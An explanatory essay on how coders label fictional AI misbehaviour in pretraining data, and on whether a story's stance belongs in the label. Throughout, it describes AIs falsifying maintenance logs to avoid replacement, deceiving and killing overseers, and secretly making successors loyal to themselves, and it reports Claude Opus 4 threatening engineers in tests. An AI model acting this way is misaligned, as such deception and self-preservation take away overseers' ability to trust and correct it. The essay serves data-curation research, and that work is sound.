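# Depiction and endorsement: why coders disagree about fictional AI misbehaviour, and whether a story's stance belongs in the label

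## What are coders labelling, and how does depicting an act differ from endorsing it?

A large language model learns mostly by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to predict the next word in a very large corpus of web pages, books, forum posts and articles. In later stages, called post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The pretraining corpus includes a good deal of writing about artificial intelligence, some of it fiction in which a machine lies to its makers or takes power from them.

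Nobody can read all of such a corpus, so researchers code it to find out what it contains. A coder is a person or a language model that assigns labels to documents by following written rules. The rules and their examples make up the codebook. *Content Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Berg, describes how researchers turn codes into categories, sort their material by category and then look for patterns.

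Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, did this at scale for storytelling in Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One team member coded some 400 short passages by hand, mostly on five-point scales, for features such as how central conflict or a character's emotions are to the passage. A language model then labelled 25,000 passages, and the team trained small classifiers on labels of that kind and ran them on about 13 million more. None of the eleven narrative features they coded records an attitude to the events, so a scene in which an AI lies to its operators could score high on conflict whether the writer admired the lie or deplored it.

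### Why label the conduct of AI characters?

The reason is a hypothesis about influence, which here means how a document in the training data changes a model's behaviour. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, set it out in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He suggested that a model trained to predict text about how powerful AI systems will have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" and uses it for cases where misaligned AIs in the training data lead to a less aligned model. A misaligned system is roughly one that acts against what its developers intend.

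Several readers of the post objected that a capable model would eventually find out about deception, however carefully developers cleaned its data. TurnTrout replied that a model may well know that deception exists, but he was concerned that training on text to the effect that "AI deceives" might strengthen the model's own tendency to deceive. He compared cleaning the data to training a model on more mathematics than code, which nobody would describe as hiding code from it.

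The effect could come about in more than one way. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a kind of role-play, in which a prompt resembles the set-up of a story about a scheming machine and the model continues it as the story would. Tice and colleagues point instead to out-of-context learning, in which a model picks up statements from its training text and applies them in different settings. Either explanation gives a reason to look for the conduct of AI characters in a document and label it.

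Opinions differ on how much this matters. Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since gone further. Euronews (2026) reported in May that the company believes internet text portraying AI as evil was the original source of the threats Claude Opus 4 made against engineers in tests, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers saying the model probably learned this behaviour from science fiction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does.

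If the hypothesis holds, developers could use labels to drop the flagged documents, or outweigh them with synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts made to resemble ordinary training documents, in which AIs behave well. Transformer also describes conditional pretraining, in which developers mark stories about AI as "good" or "bad" and train the model not to draw on the bad ones. Developers can do any of this without judging the people who wrote the stories. After a reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked for a disclaimer, TurnTrout added one advising people to intervene on AI training and leave human conversations alone.

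In Transformer's description, a "bad" story is one about a harmful AI, but a coder could just as naturally take the word to mean one that presents harm approvingly. *2001: A Space Odyssey* is bad only in the first sense, since the ship's computer kills most of the crew and few viewers come away thinking it was right.

Existing practice does not settle the question. In the most similar published task, probably, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to test a keyword filter. They sorted the documents into text unrelated to AI, neutral discussion of AI, discussion of misalignment, and a few examples of AI behaving well. The 230 documents in the misalignment group also included broad examples of intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans. The team wanted a filter that caught all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the training data.

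Part of the filter looks for particular names, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet. Another part flags any document containing both a word for an intelligent entity ("AI", "robot") and a negative word. Some of the negative words name acts, such as "kills", "manipulates" and "deceives", while others, such as "evil" and "dangerous", express opinions. The filter treats both kinds alike, and it would also flag the sentence "This AI never deceives its operators". Tice and colleagues accepted that the filter would flag too much so that it would miss little, which was sensible for an experiment on removing talk of AI altogether. But a reader can't reliably tell from a flag whether a story approves of what its AI does, or even whether the AI did anything.

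### Four invented stories about a harbour

A text depicts an act when it shows the act taking place, whatever its attitude to the act. It endorses the act when it presents it as right, admirable or justified. Stance is the attitude of the text as a whole, which a coder can mark as endorsing, condemning, mixed or unclear. An act label records only whether an AI in the text commits an act such as deceiving someone or seizing power, while a stance label records the text's attitude to that act.

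The difference between depicting an act and endorsing it is easier to see when the act stays the same and what surrounds it changes. The four stories below were invented to show this. In each, an AI called Pilot controls harbour traffic and keeps its own maintenance log. The port will replace Pilot if the log shows too many faults, so Pilot falsifies it.

Pilot narrates Story 1. It says that the port could not manage a day without it and that the false entries were a kindness to everyone. It also mentions, without seeming to notice what this implies, that the harbour crew have been guiding ships in by radio for months.

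Story 2 is a mock award speech in which a port official gives Pilot a prize for "initiative" and praises each false log entry as a feat of seamanship.

In Story 3, two ships collide after a fault sends them into the same channel. An inquiry blames the false log, because engineers would have repaired the fault if they had seen the true one. This is cautionary framing, in which the writer presents an act as a warning, usually by showing its consequences or commenting on it.

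Pilot is the hero of Story 4. The false log keeps it in service, and when a storm comes in, Pilot brings home a fishing crew that its untested replacement would have lost.

All four get the same act label, because in each one an AI deceives the people responsible for it in order to stay in operation. Stance is harder to label, partly because a text, strictly speaking, has no attitudes. Saying that a text endorses an act is shorthand for a reader's judgement that somebody approves of it, and in fiction that could be any of several people.

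### Whose approval?

The most obvious candidate for the label is a character, who acts or speaks inside the story. Another is the narrator, the voice that tells it. *Narrator*, an entry in The Living Handbook of Narratology, a scholarly reference work on storytelling, defines the narrator as the highest-level speaker within the text, distinct from the author. The real author is a person outside the text, whom the handbook's *Author* entry describes as its intellectual creator.

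Critics often distinguish the narrator and the real author from an implied author, the outlook a reader infers behind the whole work. The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term in 1961 while developing the concept of an unreliable narrator, one whose account or judgement the work gives the reader reason to doubt. A reader needs a standard to judge such a narrator against, and Booth proposed the "core norms and choices" that the work as a whole embodies. According to The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Implied Author* (2013), the implied author has no voice of its own. A reader infers its position from everything in the work, including the choice of narrator.

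A coder asked whether Story 3 endorses deception could defend any of the four values of the stance label, depending on whose attitude they consider. If Pilot defends the log when giving evidence to the inquiry, the character endorses the act. If the narrator reports the proceedings without comment, the narrator's attitude is unclear. The implied author, on the most natural reading, condemns the act, since the plot leads from the false entry to the wreck. If the real author once told an interviewer that she rather admired Pilot but regretted the loss of the ships, her attitude is mixed.

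The voices are not always easy to separate. In Story 1, Pilot is both character and narrator, so readers can find a view other than Pilot's only in the details Pilot reveals unintentionally. In Story 2, the speaker's praise is very warm, and the case for reading the story as condemnation rests entirely on the reader's sense that the writer is mocking the speaker.

The real author is the least useful of the four voices to a coder. Much of a web corpus lacks reliable information about who wrote it or why, and even a famous writer's known opinions can mislead. The Living Handbook of Narratology notes that Dostoevsky's late novels showed a remarkable understanding of ideologies he fiercely attacked as a journalist. Tolstoy's late works took positions to extremes of which Tolstoy himself was much less convinced. A coder who relied on either writer's other statements would label the writer's views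 instead of the book's. When a codebook refers to the attitude of "the text as a whole", the implied author is the closest match.

Using the implied author creates its own problem, because it rests on signs in the text that readers perceive and weigh differently. The handbook entry accepts that each reading reconstructs its own implied author. It describes *The Brothers Karamazov* as having a split one, with one Dostoevsky building a defence of God while another undermines it. Of the objections the entry records, the most serious for coding comes from Tom Kindt and Hans-Harald Müller, who complain that neither Booth nor his followers have shown how to identify the implied author of any given text. A codebook has to supply that procedure. Replacing the term does not obviously help. Ansgar Nünning proposed speaking instead of the totality of a text's formal and structural relations, which would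 be very hard for a coder to record on a form.

In 2011 the narratologist Susan Lanser suggested that critics would learn more by testing how readers form a sense of the author than by continuing to argue. Asking several coders to label the stance of the same stories would be one such test. No published study seems to measure how far coders agree when they label fictional AI misbehaviour this way.

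### What is on the page and what the coder infers

Content analysis, the social-science method behind most coding of this sort, describes this difference as one between manifest and latent content. University of Connecticut's *Content Analysis*, a guide for students, describes manifest content as the apparent and readily observable elements of a communication. Latent content is the meaning a coder infers. Colorado College's *Content Analysis*, another teaching page, gives the usual trade-off. Coders agree more readily on manifest content, but coding it ignores context and so may measure the wrong thing. Latent coding is less reliable because it depends on the coder's interpretation, but it is often more valid because it gets at what the text means.

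Story 2 shows the trade-off between agreement and accuracy. If coders count words of praise for the AI, they will agree almost perfectly but label a satire as admiration. Judging the purpose of the speech instead will probably make their labels more accurate overall, but they will sometimes disagree about that purpose.

An act can be latent in the text. Suppose that in Story 1 Pilot says only that it "tidied" the log. The coder has to infer that tidying means falsifying, and that Pilot did it to avoid replacement and not out of, say, a muddled idea of neatness. Stance can also be manifest, as when a writer ends with a paragraph that says the machine was wrong. Still, an act label usually needs a short inference from a few lines, while a stance label may need a reading of the whole work.

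Coders can agree even when they have to infer some of what they rate, as they do on the five scales for characters, which include how central a character's thoughts and emotions are. When Johnson and colleagues had further annotators repeat part of the hand-coding, agreement on those scales averaged 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far coders agree beyond chance. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. But the coders were rating how prominent something was in a three-sentence passage, and three sentences are often too few to judge stance. For example, three sentences from the middle of the award speech in Story 2 could pass for sincere praise.

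Suppose two coders receive the four Pilot stories and are told to flag documents that "promote AI deception". The first knows that the labels are meant to track influence on models and thinks any deceiving AI might set an example, so she takes this to mean any story in which an AI deceives, and flags all four. The second takes it to mean stories that present the deception with approval. He flags Story 4, doesn't flag the collision, and hesitates over the speech.

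## How do unreliable narrators and satire make coders disagree?

He hesitates because the story's attitude seems to differ from what the official says. He would have the same trouble with Story 1, where the only evidence against Pilot's account is Pilot's own remark about the harbour crew and their radios.

In both stories, a speaker in the text approves of the act, but the work as a whole, on the usual reading, does not, and the coder has to infer this difference. Errors in the stance label then tend to be large, because a coder who misses the irony will record a story that condemns the act as one that endorses it.

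### Booth's definition and the coder's problem

In 1961, Booth defined narrators as reliable if their words and conduct fit "the norms of the work", meaning the implied author's values, and unreliable if they don't. The definition fits Story 1 well. Pilot thinks lying to stay in service was kind, and if that view conflicts with the norms of the story as a whole, Pilot is unreliable.

This definition is little use to a coder. To decide whether Pilot is unreliable, she has to compare its view of the false log with the work's view. But the work's view is the stance she is trying to label, so she can't judge Pilot's reliability until she knows the stance, and by then she no longer needs to.

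Literary critics can accept this circularity. They guess at a book's norms, reread the narrator in that light and revise the guess. This is a sensible way to read a novel, but two critics who begin with different guesses can each reach a consistent reading, and neither can then use Booth's definition to show that the other is wrong.

Booth also treats the implied author partly as a person and partly as a construct of the text, which Alvarez Amoros (2021) calls an "unresolved duality". A coder who imagines a person will ask what kind of writer would invent Pilot, and why, while one who thinks of a construct will look at which details the story includes and where it puts them. These two approaches can give different answers for a short, odd text.

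*Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth* (2017) lists the reasons Booth gave for why readers misjudge narrators. The text may give readers too little warning of irony. Its norms may be too complex, subtle or private for them to infer. Or the writer may portray a character's mind so vividly that readers forget they could judge events differently from that character.

All of these could make web text hard to code. If a humour site publishes the award speech, its readers can tell from the site's name that it is satire, but a corpus may not preserve that name. A story written for a forum of harbour engineers could rely on a horror of false maintenance records that outsiders don't share. A long, intimate account of an AI waiting for its replacement might make the coder so sympathetic that they adopt the AI's view of the lie without deciding to.

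### Looking for signs of unreliability instead

One way out of the circle is to look for features that a coder can identify before knowing the work's stance on the act. The narratologist Per Krogh Hansen argued in 2007 that critics use "unreliable narrator" for very different textual phenomena, which he sorted into forms. Brei, Henry and colleagues turned three of these forms into coding rules in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025).

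Intra-narrational unreliability shows in how the narrator talks. The coder looks for "verbal tics": admissions of fault or bias, a defensive tone, digressions, hedging, inconsistencies, gaps in memory, and remarks that the reader may not believe what follows. The coder needs to find only one type of tic to apply the label.

A coder needs a second point of view to identify inter-narrational unreliability. Usually another character contradicts the narrator, but the label also covers a narrator who looks back on an unreliable younger self and shows no sign of having changed.

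Inter-textual unreliability depends on the reader's knowledge of other books. The coder asks whether the narrator resembles one of four stock types from a 1978 thesis by William Riggan. The naïf is blind to wrongs, the madman is frantic and feels persecuted, the pícaro is a rogue who cleverly justifies himself, and the clown retells a conflict so that it looks like something else.

The team used these rules to build a dataset called TUNA (Texts with Unreliable Narrators). It contains 817 first-person texts in English: 499 snippets of fiction from Project Gutenberg, 106 blog posts, 100 hotel reviews and 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The longest text is 1,050 tokens. Ten annotators, who all had or were studying for a degree in English literature, chose a label for each of the three forms, and at least two of them read each text. The work took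 an estimated 172 hours.

Annotators had to judge the narrator and ignore the situation, use only what was in the text without filling gaps, and assume that a narrator was reliable unless the text showed unreliable traits. When two annotators chose different labels, they talked it over, for about two minutes on a simple text and up to twenty on a very complicated narrator. If they still disagreed, a third person decided.

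Before those conversations, Cohen's kappa (which, like alpha, discounts agreement by chance) was 0.75 for the intra-narrational label, 0.71 for the inter-narrational and 0.73 for the inter-textual. That is good agreement for a literary judgement. The annotators agreed about as well on stock characters, which take a fair amount of interpretation, as on verbal tics, which they could often underline.

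But the annotators were agreeing on whether defined signs were present, and a text can contain a sign of unreliability even if nobody would call its narrator unreliable in Booth's sense. In one review, a business traveller complains about a Chicago hotel that a friend had recommended. The annotators marked the traveller as contradicted by another character because the friend liked the hotel. The rules call for that label, but the review contains no outlook other than the traveller's own.

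A snippet from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* shows the difficulty better. Huck has just protected Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and reproaches himself for having done wrong. TUNA labels him a naïf. Most readers think that Huck did right and that the novel endorses what he did, even though he condemns it. Pilot, the narrator of Story 1, could also pass for a naïf, but endorses an act that the story seems to condemn. An analyst who sees only this label can tell that the narrator's judgement is off, but not in which direction, and needs the direction to assign a stance label.

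The fiction samples are also short, averaging 194 tokens, and many begin and end in the middle of a story. Annotators who are allowed to use only the sample will agree more easily if it leaves out the passage that would have divided them. If Story 1 were cut off before Pilot mentions the radios, two coders would probably agree that nothing contradicts it.

Brei and colleagues deliberately leave out narrators who set out to mislead, which is the most awkward limit for research on AI deception. They follow Booth, who held that an unreliable narrator is mistaken or credits himself with qualities he lacks, and who distinguished this from conscious lying. Suppose that Pilot knows what the radios mean and tells its story to persuade the port's insurers to keep it running. The wording of Story 1 could stay the same, yet Pilot would fall outside TUNA's definition of an unreliable narrator. Its narration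 would also be a second act of deception, on top of the false log, so a coder who filled in only the act label would want to know about it. TUNA's kappas don't measure how often coders would agree on such a case.

### How language models did on the same labels

A developer labelling a whole corpus would use language models as coders. Brei and colleagues tested six: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 medium, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. They scored the models by macro-averaged F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and weights every label equally. A perfect score is 100. The table gives the best score any model reached under any training or prompting method, averaged over the four kinds of text, alongside the highest score expected from choosing labels at random.

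| Form of unreliability | Labels to choose from | Human agreement (kappa) | Best model (F1) | Random choice (F1, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational | 2 | 0.75 | 64 | about 50 |
| Inter-narrational | 3 | 0.71 | 36 | about 33 |
| Inter-textual | 5 | 0.73 | 31 | about 20 |

Kappa and F1 are different scales, so the human and model columns can't be compared directly. Still, the models did poorly. o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, scored between 42 and 44 on the two-way choice, which is worse than guessing. The models tended to report hedging and defensiveness where the annotators found none. They predicted that other characters would contradict the narrator without evidence that anyone had, and they often classified narrators as madmen for describing their emotions.

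All six models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A more recent study of satire, described below, suggests that newer models do much better, although its evidence for this comes from another model's marking.

### Two coders read Story 1

Suppose that two careful coders, Ruth and Karim, label the stance of Story 1. They agree that Pilot speaks warmly of the false entries. Both also notice that the remark about the radios contradicts Pilot's claim that the port couldn't manage a day without it. Under TUNA's rules they would both mark an inconsistency, so they agree that Pilot is an unreliable narrator.

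Ruth reasons that the crew have been doing Pilot's job for months and that Pilot hid its faults to keep its place. If Pilot is wrong about how much the port needs it, she sees no reason to believe that the false log was a kindness either. She labels the story condemning.

Karim thinks the radios show that Pilot is vain. But he finds no one in the story who is harmed by the false log or objects to it, and the only judgement of the log in the text is Pilot's own. He follows the codebook's rule against supplying what isn't in the text and labels the story as endorsing.

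Ruth and Karim both found the clue, but they disagree about what it discredits. For Ruth, the radios discredit Pilot as a judge of its own conduct, while for Karim they discredit only what Pilot says about its usefulness. Hansen's forms help coders find the clue, but none of them comes with a rule for deciding how much it discredits.

A codebook could add a rule telling coders to disregard a narrator's approval of an act whenever the text contradicts the narrator on a related matter of fact. Ruth and Karim would then agree more often, but the rule would sometimes be wrong, because a narrator can be confused about the facts and still express the work's view of what was right.

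### Everyone gets the joke, but whom is it about?

Satire usually gives readers more clues than Story 1 does, because its praise is so excessive. Yet research on television audiences suggests that disagreement about satire often comes from people who understand the joke.

The American sitcom *All in the Family* began in January 1971. Its main character, Archie Bunker, is a loud bigot who argues constantly with Mike, his liberal son-in-law. Before the first episode, an announcer explained that the programme aimed to show how absurd prejudices were by making people laugh at them. Critics worried that bigots would enjoy hearing Archie say what they thought.

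Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach tested this in a 1974 study. Johnson's 1976 master's thesis, *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire*, describes the study in detail. The researchers surveyed 237 white high-school students in a small Midwestern town and 130 Canadian adults. They measured prejudice against other ethnic groups with six questions, then split each sample at its midpoint into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced half.

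More and less prejudiced viewers found the programme about equally funny and enjoyable. In both countries, though, the more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think that Archie won in the end. Other differences were statistically significant in only one sample. The more prejudiced Americans were more likely to say that Archie made more sense than Mike, and the more prejudiced Canadians were more likely to condone his ethnic slurs and less likely to see that the programme was making fun of him.

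These are differences of degree. Most viewers in every group thought Mike made more sense, and "more prejudiced" only means above the middle of a particular sample. Later work supported part of the finding. John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht surveyed 118 white and 71 black adults in a Southern city in 1973. More prejudiced white respondents tended to like Archie more and to accept his racial views as valid, but the black respondents showed no such pattern. Stuart Surlin, who interviewed 265 viewers in Athens, Georgia, found that dogmatic people tended to agree with the characters they liked, while less dogmatic people could like Archie and disagree with him. A coder who infers that a work approves of a character's actions because the character is charming is reasoning as Surlin's dogmatic viewers did.

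Dale Johnson's own survey, of pupils at a private school in Dallas, found no link between dogmatism and seeing Archie as the target. The pupils nearly all agreed about who was right but disagreed about who was the butt of the joke. Of 89 pupils, 84 said that Mike made more sense than Archie. Asked which character the programme made fun of most, 47 named Archie's wife Edith, 34 named Archie and 8 named Mike.

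*The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) studied a harder case: deadpan satire, which is delivered with a straight face. On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative television pundit and almost never broke character. The researchers showed 332 American undergraduates the same three-minute clip, in which Colbert interviews Amy Goodman, a liberal broadcaster, and tells her that conservatives are right and liberals wrong. They then asked the students what Colbert really thought.

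More conservative students were more likely to say that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals. They were also more likely to think that he personally disliked liberal ideas and was himself conservative. The link between students' conservatism and thinking he was a Republican just missed statistical significance. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny.

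LaMarre says in WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire* that the conservative students understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but thought his real target was liberal thinking. She says the press widely misread the result as conservatives missing the joke. The students already knew the programme, and about 95 per cent said they watched it at least sometimes.

LaMarre and colleagues attribute viewers' different readings of Colbert to his deadpan delivery. Jon Stewart, who hosted *The Daily Show*, would laugh at himself and step out of character, so viewers knew how to take his jokes. Colbert didn't do this, so viewers relied on their own beliefs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every student saw the same Colbert clip and none saw a version with clearer signals. Politics was also only one of several influences on the students' answers. Adding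 it to the statistical model explained about 6 percentage points more of the variation. Women were more likely than men to think Colbert meant what he said, and that difference was as large as the one between students four steps apart on the seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative.

LaMarre's participants were students answering a survey for course credit, so the result may not carry over to coders working from a codebook. But people who code stories about AI may well arrive with opinions about whether AI is dangerous, as the students did about liberals. If those opinions affect their reading in the same way, a coder who fears AI and one who finds the fear silly could both laugh at the award speech and disagree about whom it mocks. No study seems to have tested this, though asking coders for their views on AI before they start would be easy.

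### How far trained annotators agree about irony

Coders with written rules and time to think still disagree about irony, though how much varies widely. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports a disagreement rate of 66 per cent for EPIC, a collection of short Twitter and Reddit posts that annotators marked as ironic or not. About five annotators read each post, and the rate presumably counts every post on which at least one of them dissented. If so, it is higher than it would be with two coders, because each extra annotator adds another chance of dissent.

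Agreement was higher for *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, whose annotators reached an average pairwise kappa of 0.77. *Yor-Sarc* cites 0.56 to 0.62 for earlier work in English and attributes its own result to systematic rules and native speakers' knowledge of the culture. Both probably help. But the annotators of both datasets judged only whether a post was ironic or sarcastic. The responses of Vidmar and Rokeach's viewers and LaMarre's students suggest that people can agree on that and still disagree about what the writer thinks.

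Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, come closer to the stance question. They treat a satirical news article as the work of an unreliable narrator, so its meaning lies in the difference between what the narrator presents and what the implied author believes. They asked language models to explain articles from *The Onion* and its Australian counterpart, *The Betoota Advocate*, by naming the narrator's type, the surface account, the implied author's belief and how the last two differ.

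Three people then rated a sample of 50 explanations by one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study reports their agreement as an intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical ratings where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed well on whether the explanations identified the real-world target of the satire (0.78), moderately on whether they interpreted the implied author correctly (0.49) and poorly on whether they chose the right type of narrator (0.22). On the surface account, which ought to be the easiest part, the coefficient was -0.11. This may be because most explanations got the surface right, so the ratings hardly varied and chance differences outweighed real ones.

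This is thin evidence for a coding project. The researchers did the rating themselves, they judged a model's explanations rather than the articles, and the figure for the implied author comes from only 23 explanations. That figure also describes the average of three people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's. As in the audience research, the raters agreed less about what the satirist believed than about what the satire referred to, though LaMarre's students disagreed about the target too. News satire usually refers to a real event that a rater can look up, unlike a story about an invented award ceremony for a harbour computer.

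Gupta and colleagues also found that the type of narrator depended heavily on which model did the labelling. Llama 3.1 8B called the narrator a naïf in 354 of 500 articles from *The Betoota Advocate*, while Mistral 7B chose naïf for 35 and madman for 295. Each model also favoured the same type on *The Onion*. A project that used either one as its only coder would get labels that looked consistent but reflected the model's bias more than the texts. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better on a smaller set of articles, giving a well-justified type in at least 95 per cent of cases. However, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked those answers, and the human raters checked none of them.

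A codebook could borrow TUNA's default and tell coders to take praise as sincere unless the text clearly signals otherwise. Coders would then agree more often, but they would also label good deadpan satire as endorsement, because deadpan writers withhold that signal.

### Two coders read Story 2

Ruth and Karim both see at once that the award speech is satire and that the official is a fool, so they disregard his praise without needing the default.

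Ruth labels the story condemning, mainly because the official speaks for the people Pilot deceived. Nobody in his position could sincerely admire each forged entry as a feat of seamanship, so she thinks the writer has him admire them to show how bad the forgery was.

Karim thinks the writer is mocking the port, where managers give out prizes for "initiative" and evidently never read their own maintenance records. He sees Pilot as like the clever servant in old comedies, who outwits a foolish master while the audience cheers, so he labels the story "endorsing".

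Ruth and Karim disagree at the same step as before, when they decide what the clue discredits. Here the clue is the absurdity of the praise, which Ruth counts against the forgery and Karim against the port. If the codebook's only question were whether the official's praise was sincere, both would answer no, and the analyst would see perfect agreement. Adding a question about whom the writer is mocking would reveal the disagreement.

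## Does casting the AI as villain or hero, or ending in disaster, settle what a story endorses?

Karim thought the award speech endorses the forgery partly because Pilot is cast as a clever servant. A coder with hundreds of stories to label will often be tempted to reason this way because it is much quicker than weighing every detail.

Coders can use four cues as shortcuts to a story's stance: the AI's role (hero, villain or victim), its motive, the outcome of the act, and explicit comment, where the narrator or a trusted character judges the act. All four are usually easier to identify than the stance itself, and they often indicate it correctly. A writer who disapproves of an act will tend to give it to a villain with a bad motive, make it end badly and have somebody say it was wrong.

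But the cues can suggest different stances on the same act. The table below takes one act from each of four works: Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The stance label in brackets is the one a coder might choose from that cue alone.

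| Act | Role | Motive | Outcome | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 kills most of the crew (*2001*) | Villain (condemning) | To protect the mission and itself (mixed) | Four people die and the survivor disconnects HAL (condemning) | None (unclear) |
| Ava deceives a visitor in order to escape (*Ex Machina*) | Captive, later a killer (mixed) | Freedom and survival (endorsing) | Ava gets out, one man dies and another is trapped (mixed) | None (unclear) |
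| Mike poses as a human revolutionary (*The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*) | Hero (endorsing) | Mostly company and amusement (unclear) | The lunar colony wins its independence (endorsing) | A fond narrator (endorsing) |
| Agent-4 secretly works to make its successor loyal to itself (*AI 2027*) | Villain (condemning) | Its own goals (condemning) | Depends on the ending | Little (unclear) |

Some of these cells are debatable, but no row has the same label throughout. A villain may also influence an audience, or a model trained on the story, as much as a hero does, but a story's effects wouldn't show a coder what it endorses.

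### A villain with the best arguments

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, the head of a technology company, keeps Ava locked in his house and invites a young programmer, Caleb, to test whether she has a mind. Ava asks Caleb whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. When he says no, she asks why anyone should do that to her, and he has no good answer. She wins his trust and help, takes part in killing Nathan, and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

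If nobody in the film can answer Ava's question, a coder might conclude that the film endorses her point. But a dangerous deceiver would naturally be persuasive, so the coder could instead read the strength of her argument as part of a warning.

The film also supports the argument independently of Ava, through recordings Caleb finds of earlier machines in captivity, one of which batters its own arms to pieces trying to get out. But the recordings only support the claim that Nathan has no right to keep Ava prisoner. They don't justify abandoning Caleb, who was trying to free her. A coder who gives the film one stance label for "what Ava does" has to average two judgements, and would do better to label the escape and the abandonment separately.

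### A hero who regrets the lie

Heinlein's Mike is the computer that runs a lunar colony for its governing Authority. Mike has become conscious, hides this from the Authority, and helps a group of friends start a revolution. It also invents a leader for the revolution, Adam Selene, whom the colonists take for a real man. The narrator, a computer technician called Mannie, presents the deception as clever and justified. A coder who inferred from Mike's role as a hero that the story endorses this deception would probably be right.

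The same shortcut would fail if Story 4 had one more page. Suppose Pilot brings the fishing crew home, hands the port the true log, and tells the engineers that falsifying the earlier one was wrong and that they should never again trust a record it can edit. Pilot's role as hero and the crew's survival haven't changed, but the extra page gives readers good reason to think the writer disapproves of the lie, even though the rescue depended on it.

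"Mixed" may be the right label for this version if the writer seems torn about the log. But a coder might choose it only because she likes Pilot and dislikes the forgery, which would be a mistake because a writer can admire a character without admiring everything that character does.

### A warning in which the AI wins

*AI 2027* has two endings, so it is a convenient test of the outcome cue. Agent-4, an AI that does research for a leading company, is assigned to build its successor and secretly plans to make it loyal to Agent-4. In one ending, the company presses on, Agent-4's successors take control and humanity dies. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down. Agent-4 forms its plan before the story divides, so both endings share that part of the text.

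If the codebook told coders to label a story condemning when the AI fails or suffers for what it did, they would label the *AI 2027* ending with a shutdown as condemning and the one with human extinction as endorsing, which is absurd. A rule based on harm to people would label *AI 2027* correctly but mislabel Heinlein's novel, which presents the revolution as justified even though Mike's side kills people by bombarding Earth with rocks.

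Tice and colleagues reprint a passage from an AI Futures Project scenario in which an AI, Agent-4, sets out to solve the problem of "how to make Agent-5 aligned to Agent-4". The narration reports this flatly, with little explicit comment to indicate the story's stance. They gave the passage to a language model as source material for a test question about whether an AI would build a successor loyal to itself or to its developers, and for that purpose they needed only the act. A coder labelling the story's stance would learn more from knowing that the AI Futures Project published the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation, if the corpus preserved that information.

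### A warning that blames the makers

After the surviving astronaut disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that HAL knew the real purpose of the mission and the astronauts who were awake did not. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, which he wrote alongside the film, explains HAL's breakdown as a conflict between its purpose of reporting accurately and its orders to keep a secret from the crew. On this account, much of the fault lies with the officials who gave the orders.

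A story can excuse an act without endorsing it. Someone who excuses an act accepts that it was wrong but thinks the one who did it is not fully to blame, while someone who justifies it claims that it was right. Clarke's novel goes a long way towards excusing HAL, but it doesn't suggest that killing the crew was right. A coder who confuses excuse with justification might conclude that a story which blames the officials can't be condemning HAL, and choose "mixed" or even "endorsing".

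Karim's argument about the award speech has the same weakness. He may be right that the writer is mocking the port's managers, but a writer can think they are fools and still think the forgery is wrong. A codebook could deal with this by having separate questions for who is to blame and what stance the story takes.

### How well do annotators agree about roles?

Researchers who study news have tried coding heroes and villains on a fairly large scale. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams built systems to identify such roles automatically. The organisers supplied articles in five languages about climate change and the war in Ukraine. Two annotators coded each article, choosing from 22 roles grouped under protagonist, antagonist and innocent.

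Krippendorff's alpha for the roles was 0.52 overall and 0.46 for the English articles. The annotators also labelled the "narratives" in each article, which are recurring claims that promote a view of events, such as that Russia is the victim. Alpha was 0.46 for those labels and 0.45 for the dominant narrative of the whole article. Piskorski and colleagues cite 0.667 as the recommended minimum for the narrative labels, but add that agreement was lower on earlier tasks of similar complexity.

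They also observe that agreement fell as annotators judged larger units of text. If that held for fiction, coders would tend to agree less about stance, because it belongs to the whole work. But the English figures don't fit the pattern neatly, since alpha was 0.39 for narratives in paragraphs and 0.41 for the dominant narrative in whole articles. The lists of labels also differed between the tasks, so unit size can't be the only explanation.

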